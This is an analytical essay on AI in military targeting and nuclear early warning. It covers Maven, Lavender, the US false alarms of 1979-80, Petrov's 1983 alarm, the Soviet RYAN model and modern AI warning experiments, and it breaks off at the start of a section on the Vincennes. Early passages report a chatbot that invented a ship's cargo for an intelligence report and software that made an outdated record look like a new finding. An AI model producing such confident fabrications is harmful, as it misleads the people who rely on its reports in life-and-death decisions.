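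Maven passed on a false entry in a database, unlike the chatbot, which invented a cargo. A human planner using the same database could have chosen the same building. If the anonymous accounts are right, Maven contributed by producing recommendations faster than people could check them and by making an outdated record look like a new finding. AI might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, which could have flagged the school for a person to examine.

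As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. But that leaves open whether the person had a realistic chance of finding the mistake. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

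In an earlier case, the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports that helicopters killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly but the commander misjudged the threat. Better sensors and software can make such errors more common by showing commanders more things to misjudge.

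Shabibi argues that nobody has produced evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, which is a fair challenge to its advocates. The rise in deaths mentioned in Shabibi's title is weaker evidence against Maven, because civilian deaths also depend on the pace and location of the bombing.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claims that humans play only a nominal role in targeting concern Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, which would mean about 3,700 people if that rate held across the whole list. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.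 That check would not catch a male civilian marked by mistake.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts disagree partly about what people did in practice, and a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show that busy officers carried one out. Outsiders also can't verify the reported 20 seconds of review per target or the reported 10 per cent error rate.

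### From press reports to nuclear warning

Much of this evidence comes from unnamed people speaking to reporters, and it is easy to count the same report more than once. Several outlets covered the Chinese ship, for example, but they were repeating a single CNN report that had four sources.

If the sources are truthful, news reports like these can show that a certain kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had occurred before but gave no count, and nobody outside the military knows how many chatbot-assisted reports were correct or how many bad ones an analyst caught before passing them on. Journalists hear more about failures than about uneventful successes, which makes AI look worse than it is. Secrecy has the opposite effect, since a false alarm in a nuclear warning centre would be harder to leak than a cancelled boarding. A lack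 of such stories is therefore only weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

The cases apply less well to tactical warning, which has protections that the analyst with the chatbot lacked, including the two-sensor rule and crews who practise for false alarms. Strategic warning is much closer to the case of the Chinese ship. An analyst might ask a chatbot whether a rival is moving warheads out of storage, get a confidently worded but wrong answer, and pass it up to commanders in the usual format. The commanders could check it only by going back to the original intelligence, as the officials did with the ship.

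That check is possible in a crisis that develops over several days. It would be much harder in the minutes after a missile alarm, when officers might already be relying on the mistaken report. Larry Lewis, a former US adviser on civilian harm (not the nonproliferation scholar of the same surname), told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Armed forces can learn this way from a bad air strike, terrible as the harm is, but a nuclear command has to find its errors in exercises and false alarms.

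## What the record of nuclear false alarms shows

The fullest public record of nuclear false alarms comes from the United States in 1979 and 1980, when faults in the warning computers made nonexistent Soviet attacks appear on American screens. Two senators investigated, and the government later declassified the memos in which Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarms to President Carter. The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 are at least as famous, but outsiders know them mostly from interviews and memoirs.

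### An alarm about twice a week

American officers at the time had three levels of conference call for a possible attack. Duty officers at the command posts held a missile display conference to look at anything unusual. A threat assessment conference added senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, gave the Senate these counts:

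| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

So officers considered a possible attack on North America about twice a week, and they almost always dismissed it at the lowest level.

The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine missile off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, got the call at four in the morning and said afterwards that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one looked threatening. Computer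 faults caused the other two conferences.

NORAD told the senators that its computers and communications equipment produced false information only two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June 1980. Sensors picked up thousands of unusual signals over the same period, yet computer faults accounted for half of the serious alarms. One likely reason is that a computer fault can easily look like 200 missiles, which a natural heat source rarely does.

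### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The system automatically sent the warning to other command centres. The attack was a test scenario that had somehow entered the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander was unsure whether the fault lay with a person, the computer or both, and engineers could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money.

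The simulated attack looked realistic because it was designed to. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that it had all the signs of a strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at more than one command centre, so it didn't look like a local glitch.

Sensor data showed that the 1979 warning was false. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Brown explains that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Staff at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed this within a minute because they received some sensor data directly, bypassing NORAD's computer. The conference rejected the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes, counted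 from when the test data appeared.

Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off during the alarm, though the president was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that nuclear forces had not gone on higher alert and that new rules for the test computer had eliminated any chance of a repeat. At most, the rules eliminated the chance of this particular fault recurring.

### June 1980: the faulty chip

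NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages formatted as real attack reports, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In May 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that composed these messages apparently began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed no missiles, and its staff had no way to see what they were sending to the other posts.

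On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. The alarm on 3 June lasted half an hour. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, pieced together the timetable from several official accounts that disagree on details. The main steps in Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) are:

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
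| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
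| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |

The officers told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed, which officers there had good reason to doubt because the Pentagon itself had not been hit.

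Standing down still took 32 minutes, about as long as a missile from Russia would take to arrive. Hart and Goldwater say the threat assessment conference was held to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this much too generous and thinks the officers were following their checklists, which had no instructions for when nobody trusted the screen. The plane in the Pacific took off 11 minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false, which supports Podvig's reading.

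On 6 June, NORAD deliberately ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and stayed on alert for 17 minutes, although NORAD rejected the warning almost immediately. Hart and Goldwater defend sending out the crews as prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape a real attack, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber left on a nuclear mission. But Soviet officers could have noticed the alert and responded with one of their own. Asked about this by journalists, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

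The investigators' diagnosis was probably right, but it left some questions unanswered. NORAD later could not make the chip fail again, and stray twos do not explain why one screen showed 9,000 missiles in May and another showed six in June.

One senior official may have believed a false warning for several minutes. In a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes, Robert Gates, later defence secretary, writes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was called at three in the morning and told that 250 missiles were on their way, then 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The story is second-hand and its date is uncertain. The archive placed it in November 1979, while Podvig connects it with 3 June 1980. If the story is accurate,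 the last adviser before the president believed the computer's warning until he heard about data from a separate source.

Officials differed on how serious the danger was. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. Auditors from the GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The GAO also found that false events had continued after the repairs.

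### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking satellite warnings, had about ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

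Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the probable cause of the false alarm. The satellite viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the equinox, the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile fields, and high clouds could reflect sunlight toward the satellite. As different clouds reflected the light, the computer counted more launches.

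Petrov had no good independent source to consult. According to case studies by Chatham House, a London think tank, he checked other satellites in the same network, and their readings matched the warning. This agreement was weak evidence of an attack, because satellites built to the same design can make the same mistake. Poor weather prevented a visual check. The ground radars showed nothing, which Petrov later gave as one of his reasons, but Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that they would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. By Forden and colleagues' figures, the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so even in a real attack the radars would have detected nothing for the first 15 minutes. If Petrov had only ten minutes, the lack of a radar detection was almost no evidence that the alarm was false.

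Stanislav Petrov relied mainly on judgment when he reported the 1983 Soviet satellite warning as a false alarm. His superiors had taught him that an American attack would be massive, but the system showed only five missiles. He also knew that the system had gone into service before it was ready, because he had spent weeks debugging its main computer. The warning's high reliability rating made him suspicious too, since he did not think the system could technically achieve it in those conditions. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

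The popular claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war is overstated. The warning may have reached the General Staff automatically, and people there would have made their own assessment. Podvig also says that standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil before firing back. Petrov still made a good decision with poor information.

Petrov's reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when the screens showed the kind of massive attack he had learned to expect. Checking the satellite data directly exposed the 1979 false alarm, but it would not have helped Petrov, because in his case the satellite data were wrong. The American two-sensor rule is meant to catch this kind of error.

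### January 1995: the Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars correctly detected a real rocket, which American and Norwegian scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It resembled a Trident, an American submarine missile. PBS Frontline's *a close call* reports that the radar crew saw it separate into several sections, as a Trident would when releasing its warheads. A Trident fired from that area could have reached the Russian mainland in ten minutes. Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve many missiles offered no reassurance in this case, because Russian officers feared that an American attack might begin with a single high-altitude nuclear explosion to blind their radars.

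Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crew. The Russians ruled out an attack by tracking the rocket until they could see it was heading away from Russia. Most accounts say this took minutes, but PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* points out that Russia has never officially disclosed the details.

President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares conflicting accounts of how dangerous this was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert had reached the briefcase automatically but had ended within minutes. Podvig doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin that day, thinks officials may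 have staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Podvig's version is the most convincing, since the Kremlin wanted to look strong during the war in Chechnya, but no public document settles the matter.

Russian sensors detected another Norwegian research rocket in January 1999, and the military calmly announced that it was harmless, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Norway had again given notice, which this time seems to have got through.

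### What four good outcomes prove

These cases are evidence against the strongest version of the critics' fourth premise, that officers under pressure will usually accept a system's output. In 1979 and 1980, duty officers came to doubt the attack warnings on their screens within minutes by checking them against data that the faults had not affected.

But there are too few cases to show how reliable such officers are. Officers who wrongly accepted one serious alarm in three would still have a 20 per cent chance of getting four in a row right, as the Americans did with their four threat assessment conferences. Historians can also study only the alarms that did not end in nuclear war. A mistake by duty officers could still have left a record without causing a war, because it would have had to get past several other people before anyone launched. Secrecy conceals other cases. The public did not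 learn of the six-second alarm in May 1980 until 2012, or of Petrov's until the 1990s.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the real Soviet launches of March 1980 came between the two computer failures.

The record also contains no real attacks, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time, just as these officers were. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Similarly, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

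### Why nearly every alarm is false

Simple arithmetic shows why disbelieving the alarms has been such a good policy. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones. RAND researchers found that the United States does not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

Suppose the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm a year. Over 1,000 years, the system would give, on average, about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones. Each alarm therefore has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real.

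If engineers made false alarms 100 times rarer, one would expect ten in 1,000 years, along with the same 0.99 real alarms. An alarm would then be much more likely to be real, but the chance would still be only about 9 per cent.

An alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis, even if the machine stays the same. If the chance of an attack this week is 1 in 100 and the machine still gives one false alarm a year, an alarm this week has about a 34 per cent chance of being real. An officer who had learned from years of false alarms to assume every alarm is false would badly misjudge those odds, as would one who trusted the machine completely.

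### How a better machine can make a worse system

If there are *f* false alarms a year and a person wrongly approves a share *d* of them, there are *f* × *d* false confirmations a year. The values below are also invented.

| | *f* | *d* | False confirmations a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, sceptical officers | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Better machine, much more trusting officers | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 33 years |
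| Better machine, slightly more trusting officers | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 200 years |

In the second row, the machine produces a tenth as many false alarms, but the officers are 30 times more likely to approve one, so the system is three times worse. In the third row, their deference grows only fivefold, and the system is twice as safe. In general, the system gets safer if deference grows by a smaller factor than false alarms shrink.

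The damage also has a limit because *d* cannot exceed 1. A machine with 100 times fewer false alarms could not do worse than the old arrangement in the table, even if officers approved everything it showed them. Supporters of AI in early warning could reasonably aim for an improvement of that size, but they would have trouble proving they had achieved it. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, sees the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge, so a false alarm rate measured in peacetime might not hold in a crisis.

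Officers may well defer more to machines as the machines improve. The officers of 1980 dealt with possible threats twice a week and knew that these came to nothing, and Petrov distrusted a system whose faults he had helped to fix. Officers whose system had not given a false alarm for ten years would have neither experience. Some extra trust would be justified, because an alarm from a better machine is more likely to be real. Experiments with soldiers and civilians could measure how much people actually defer. Other people would also still have to act on a false confirmation before it could lead to war.

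### Checks that share the machine's data

The value of *d* depends on what officers can see as well as on their character. If a real attack and a false alarm produce identical screens, and the officer has no other information, an officer who approves 95 per cent of real warnings will also approve 95 per cent of false ones. Greater scepticism will lower both figures equally. To reject false warnings while accepting real ones, the officer needs evidence unaffected by the machine's error.

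The officers of 1979 and 1980 had such evidence because they could see the sensor displays alongside the computer's output. Petrov's extra satellites gave him much less. The Soviet Union apparently learned from this. The year after Petrov's false alarm, it began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not blind satellites at both angles at once.

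Some improvements to warning systems remove clues that help officers recognise a false alarm. In June 1980 officers grew suspicious partly because the command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD then switched to a backup computer that sent every command centre the same information. The switch was sensible, but an error in that computer would have looked the same everywhere, as the test scenario did in 1979. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system had produced the assessment.

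After the June alarms, SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with data coming directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. Like the two-sensor rule, this comparison would be worth little if one AI program processed both sets of data.

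## Computer models that predict an enemy's intent, from RYAN to AI

Satellites and radars exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but they can't check strategic warning in the same way, because an enemy may decide to attack before moving any forces, and large movements of forces may be only an exercise. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to overcome this problem with a project called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", which used lists of warning signs and a computer.

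Popular accounts often merge two separate efforts under the name RYAN. Intelligence officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike, while analysts in Moscow used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power.

### Blood banks and car parks

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, started the collection programme in 1981. The National Security Archive (2018) published two secret speeches in which he told officers that their main objective was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike. KGB stations abroad got their first instructions in November 1981, according to the CIA study *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997). That date comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain.

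Gordievsky later published a KGB directive of February 1983 that set seven immediate tasks and 13 longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Some of these would have been very poor signs of an attack, though watching missile depots might have given real warning.

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), a study based on Warsaw Pact archives, found that the list grew to include unusually full car parks at the White House, officials abruptly leaving dinners, and the mass slaughter of livestock. It reached 292 signs in 1986. East Germany's security service, the Stasi, was then covering 226 of them, according to its *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986). But the Stasi still had no reliable way to monitor the West's strategic nuclear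 forces, which mattered more than anything else on the list.

A list this long produces alarms by chance. If each of the 226 signs had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary week for unrelated reasons, at least one would appear in about 90 per cent of weeks.

Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, records a KGB general, Shapkin, warning the East Germans not to be misled by a large number of signs. Shapkin also worried about missing a real attack. About a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack might produce only some of the signs. He wanted to limit the list to steps that an attacker could not skip. Two years later the Stasi was still trying to work out which signs these were, and was proposing to add more.

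### What the computer calculated

Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence for the White House. The US government declassified the report, with deletions, in 2015.

The KGB put the model into service in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without one. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

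The program gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score reported for 1984 |
| 40 | The danger line, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

A partly deleted passage also mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but the deletion hides the source of this claim. The Advisory Board found no sign that the model was connected to military plans or that the Politburo had based any plans on its results. It called the model's influence on the Politburo unclear, although it suspected that leaders trained as engineers would find a number persuasive.

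A score of 45 meant that the Soviet Union had 45 per cent of American power; it did not measure American intentions. KGB analysts assumed that a decisively stronger United States might attack, and they could not test that assumption with any of the 40,000 elements. The United States had been far ahead in nuclear weapons in the 1950s and had not attacked, which is some evidence against the assumption.

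The choice of weights could also move the score across the danger line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union scores 70 for military power, 20 for its economy and 25 for political influence. With weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the total is 35 + 6 + 5 = 46. Moving 15 points of weight from military power to the economy gives 24.5 + 9 + 5 = 38.5, which puts the country below the danger line even though only the weights have changed. Factors drawn from a long industrial war would probably give the economy a lot of weight, but a nuclear war might end before factories could produce more weapons.

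The KGB may still have been right that the Soviet Union was vulnerable. American simulations suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The mistake was to treat this vulnerability as evidence that an attack was likely.

Miles gives a very different account of the computing, describing RYAN in 1983 as a research project years from being reliable. A month before the NATO exercise that November, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions had yet to be made. In 1986 the Stasi still listed a plan for using computers among its future tasks. But Fischer reports that the KGB had already used a computer program in early 1981 for an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Most likely, the model of the balance of power was running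 while the system for processing warning signs was unfinished. Historians can't confirm this without the KGB's files.

### How reports could feed on themselves

In the usual story, officers sent in warning signs they did not believe, the computer turned them into a frightening number, and the leaders demanded more reports. There is some evidence for such a loop, but not for the computer's part in it:

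1. KGB headquarters assumed that the West might be preparing an attack and told its officers what to look for.
2. Officers reported what they found. Gordievsky said they had to pass on alarming information even if they were sceptical of it.
3. The information reached the leaders. Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, wrote that it went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.
4. Worried leaders gave the search a higher priority, which produced more reports.

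The Advisory Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle". The KGB's instructions to its officers survive, but the claims about sceptical officers and briefing books come from former officers' recollections. The Board largely inferred the effect on the leaders. The model's known inputs were measures of national power, and no published document shows anyone feeding it the officers' reports.

The loop could work without a computer. Suppose intelligence stations in ten countries have orders to watch for blood drives, and a Western charity holds one in each country. Each officer thinks the drive means nothing but reports it anyway. Headquarters then has ten matching reports that look like independent confirmation, but they share a single innocent cause and don't include the officers' doubts.

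By 1984 the KGB was giving field officers tasks derived from the list instead of the list itself, partly to avoid "boilerplate language", according to Wolf's note. This made it harder for officers to copy back the expected answers, but it did not help preserve their doubts.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in a command-post exercise called Able Archer 83. In its February directive, the KGB had warned that a real attack might be disguised as manoeuvres. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November he saw an urgent telegram from Moscow reporting an alert at American bases. He concluded that the KGB feared the countdown to war had begun.

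Historians who think this was a real war scare have other evidence. The Advisory Board reported that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Days after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression. General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, later said that his unit and others had gone on combat alert. The National Security Archive wrote in an earlier posting that new features of the exercise, including new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, matched signs on the KGB's own list. Even so, the archive accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

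Miles argues that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise might be an attack. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram. The East German military knew the exercise's script in advance, and Czechoslovak intelligence wrote barely more than a page about it. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the scenario turned nuclear. The Politburo discussed only domestic matters at its next meeting, on 15 November, although it had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. Miles also notes that the General Staff readily accepted Petrov's judgment that the satellite alarm of 26 September was false.

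The two sides draw on the same witnesses. Yesin also said that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise. In 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. Miles quotes this as evidence that Andropov did not expect an attack, but leaves out his next words, "Maybe I am wrong," which the National Security Archive includes.

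Miles makes the stronger argument about the exercise itself. The alert's end date is especially hard to explain if Soviet commanders feared a surprise attack. But his evidence that RYAN's computing was unfinished doesn't show that the project was harmless, since officers were already sending in reports. RYAN probably made already suspicious Soviet leaders somewhat more suspicious, but there is little sign that it brought anyone close to launching.

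Some claims that RYAN did more harm rest on very little evidence. Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, infers from a mention of "clear-headedness" in the Stasi files that officials were worried about a lack of it, and that RYAN increased the danger of war. Wolf's note mentions clear-headedness only as something new staff should learn in training.

RYAN continued after Cold War tensions had eased. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, dates the KGB and Stasi's joint work on the project from 1981 to 1989. In April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, the KGB was still listing signs to watch for in *About detection of indicators for a sudden nuclear missile attack*.

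### Modern attempts

The US military has since returned to the idea with far better data. General Glen VanHerck, then head of NORAD and US Northern Command, began the Global Information Dominance Experiments in 2020. All 11 American combatant commands took part in the third, in July 2021. Software searched satellite images, radar data and other sources for changes from the normal pattern, such as extra cars in a car park or a submarine getting ready to leave port. It then alerted an analyst, who could point another sensor there. VanHerck said this could give commanders days of warning instead of hours or minutes, and that humans would still make the decisions.

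VanHerck's claim of days of notice is plausible for military activity. Software can count the cars at hundreds of bases every day, which no KGB station could have done, and it can learn what a normal day looks like. The Stasi likewise insisted in a 1986 report that analysts could judge unusual events only against a continuously monitored normal situation. But knowing days ahead that a submarine is about to sail doesn't reveal whether it will fire. VanHerck also gave no figures for how many of the alerts were false.

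More data also produces more coincidences. If software monitors 10,000 patterns and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of looking odd on an ordinary day, analysts will get about ten meaningless alerts a day. Filtering the alerts, like filtering missile tracks, might remove a real warning.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office took over the experiments in 2023 and focused more on sharing data between commands and with allies. The space-threat software that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in 2026 would add a confidence score to each alert.

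A smaller American project, Raven Sentry, made predictions of this kind that could be properly tested. It forecast insurgent attacks on towns in Afghanistan, using records of past attacks, the weather, local events and activity at known staging areas. Insurgents attacked often, so analysts could soon see whether a forecast had been right. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who described the project in 2024, put its accuracy at about 70 per cent by October 2020.

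| | RYAN's collection programme | RYAN's computer model | Information Dominance Experiments, 2021 | Raven Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Officers' reports of listed signs | 40,000 measures of national power | Satellite images, radar and other data | Past attacks, weather, local events, activity at staging areas |
| Weighting | Headquarters' judgment | Weights in the KGB's database | Departures from a normal pattern, which analysts then interpreted | Patterns learned from past attacks |
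| Testing | No real attack to test against | The same | Exercises | Comparison with real attacks |
| Possible feedback | Asking for signs produces more reports of them | A low score makes leaders more suspicious | US forces respond to an alert, and the adversary reacts | Troops sent to a threatened town deter the attack, so a good forecast looks wrong |

The modern systems are clearly better than RYAN at collecting data, but their predictions of nuclear intent are just as hard to test. AI could also worsen the feedback in which requests for warning signs produce reports of them. An analyst who asks a chatbot for signs that a rival is preparing to attack is making the same request that KGB headquarters made of its officers in 1983, and will get an answer in seconds. If other analysts ask about the same intelligence, their reports may look like independent findings even though they share a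 source.

### Why intent is so hard to test

Engineers can test a launch detector on the hundreds of rockets that countries and companies fire every year. No nuclear-armed state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another, so there are no real cases on which to test a model that predicts nuclear intent, and nobody can calculate what share of real attacks it would predict.

Conventional wars offer a few substitutes, but they are hard to learn from. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 without invading, then massed them again that winter and invaded. The second time, American officials were worried partly because Russia was moving blood supplies towards the border, so the KGB's interest in blood had some basis. Still, a program trained on a few dozen such cases could easily rely on features peculiar to one country or decade. Engineers could add thousands of simulated crises,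 but the program would then learn the designers' beliefs about how enemies behave.

Predictions of intent can also be impossible to check, even afterward. Unlike a missile launch, which either happened or did not, a leader's intent may be undecided or may change. If a predicted attack never comes, the prediction may have been wrong, or the enemy may have been deterred. To use November 1983 as a training example, an engineer would have to record whether Soviet leaders feared an attack, which historians still dispute after 40 years.

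Adversaries also use deception. Gordievsky was working for Britain while the KGB was sending out its list, so a NATO country planning an attack could have avoided many of the signs on that list. According to Fischer, American naval forces near the Soviet Union were already using concealment and deception to get past Soviet early warning.

Fear of deception can make a theory impossible to disprove. The Stasi's 1986 additions counted it as a sign of tension if Western intelligence services became more active, if their agents abroad became less active, or if the services kept to their usual routine when other events should have made them busier. These can't all be evidence of an attack, because in any given situation the chances of more, less and unchanged activity add up to 100 per cent, whether or not an attack is coming. If two of the three are more likely before an attack, the third must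 be less likely and should reassure the analyst.

A state that acts on a warning also changes what it is trying to predict. If it raises its alert level, the adversary may do the same, which will seem to confirm the warning. This nearly happened in 1983. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, saw Soviet forces going on alert during Able Archer and advised against raising American readiness in response. The Advisory Board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet alert might mean.

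American intelligence agencies also had trouble judging intent. In 1984 they declared that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board objected to their certainty and recommended weighting each plausible explanation by its probability and by the harm of wrongly rejecting it. For example, there might be a 10 per cent chance that Soviet fears are real and a 90 per cent chance that they are propaganda. If wrongly rejecting the first explanation would do 100 units of harm and wrongly rejecting the second would do five, the expected harm is 10 units for rejecting the first and 4.5 for rejecting the second. Planning for real fears is therefore safer, although they are much less likely.

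This is a better way to use an uncertain judgment than turning it into one confident score, and AI could help analysts draw up the competing explanations. But Andropov could have justified RYAN with the same reasoning, because even a tiny chance of a surprise attack is a grave risk. The reasoning doesn't show how to respond to that risk. Perroots's caution did little harm even if he was wrong about Soviet fears, while a Soviet leader who hedged by striking first would have started the war he was trying to avoid.

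## What the Aegis and Patriot shootdowns show about human approval

No leader has ever approved a nuclear launch because of a false warning, so the closest real cases come from air defence. Crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft they mistook for attackers, and investigators could later compare what the computers had recorded with what people reported and approved.

By a fairly reliable account, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries trusted software that had misclassified two allied aircraft in 2003. This case is usually paired with the 1988 shootdown of an airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes to show that people can err by trusting software or by rejecting it. But the claim that the Vincennes crew rejected software that had correctly recognised the airliner does not hold up.

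### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

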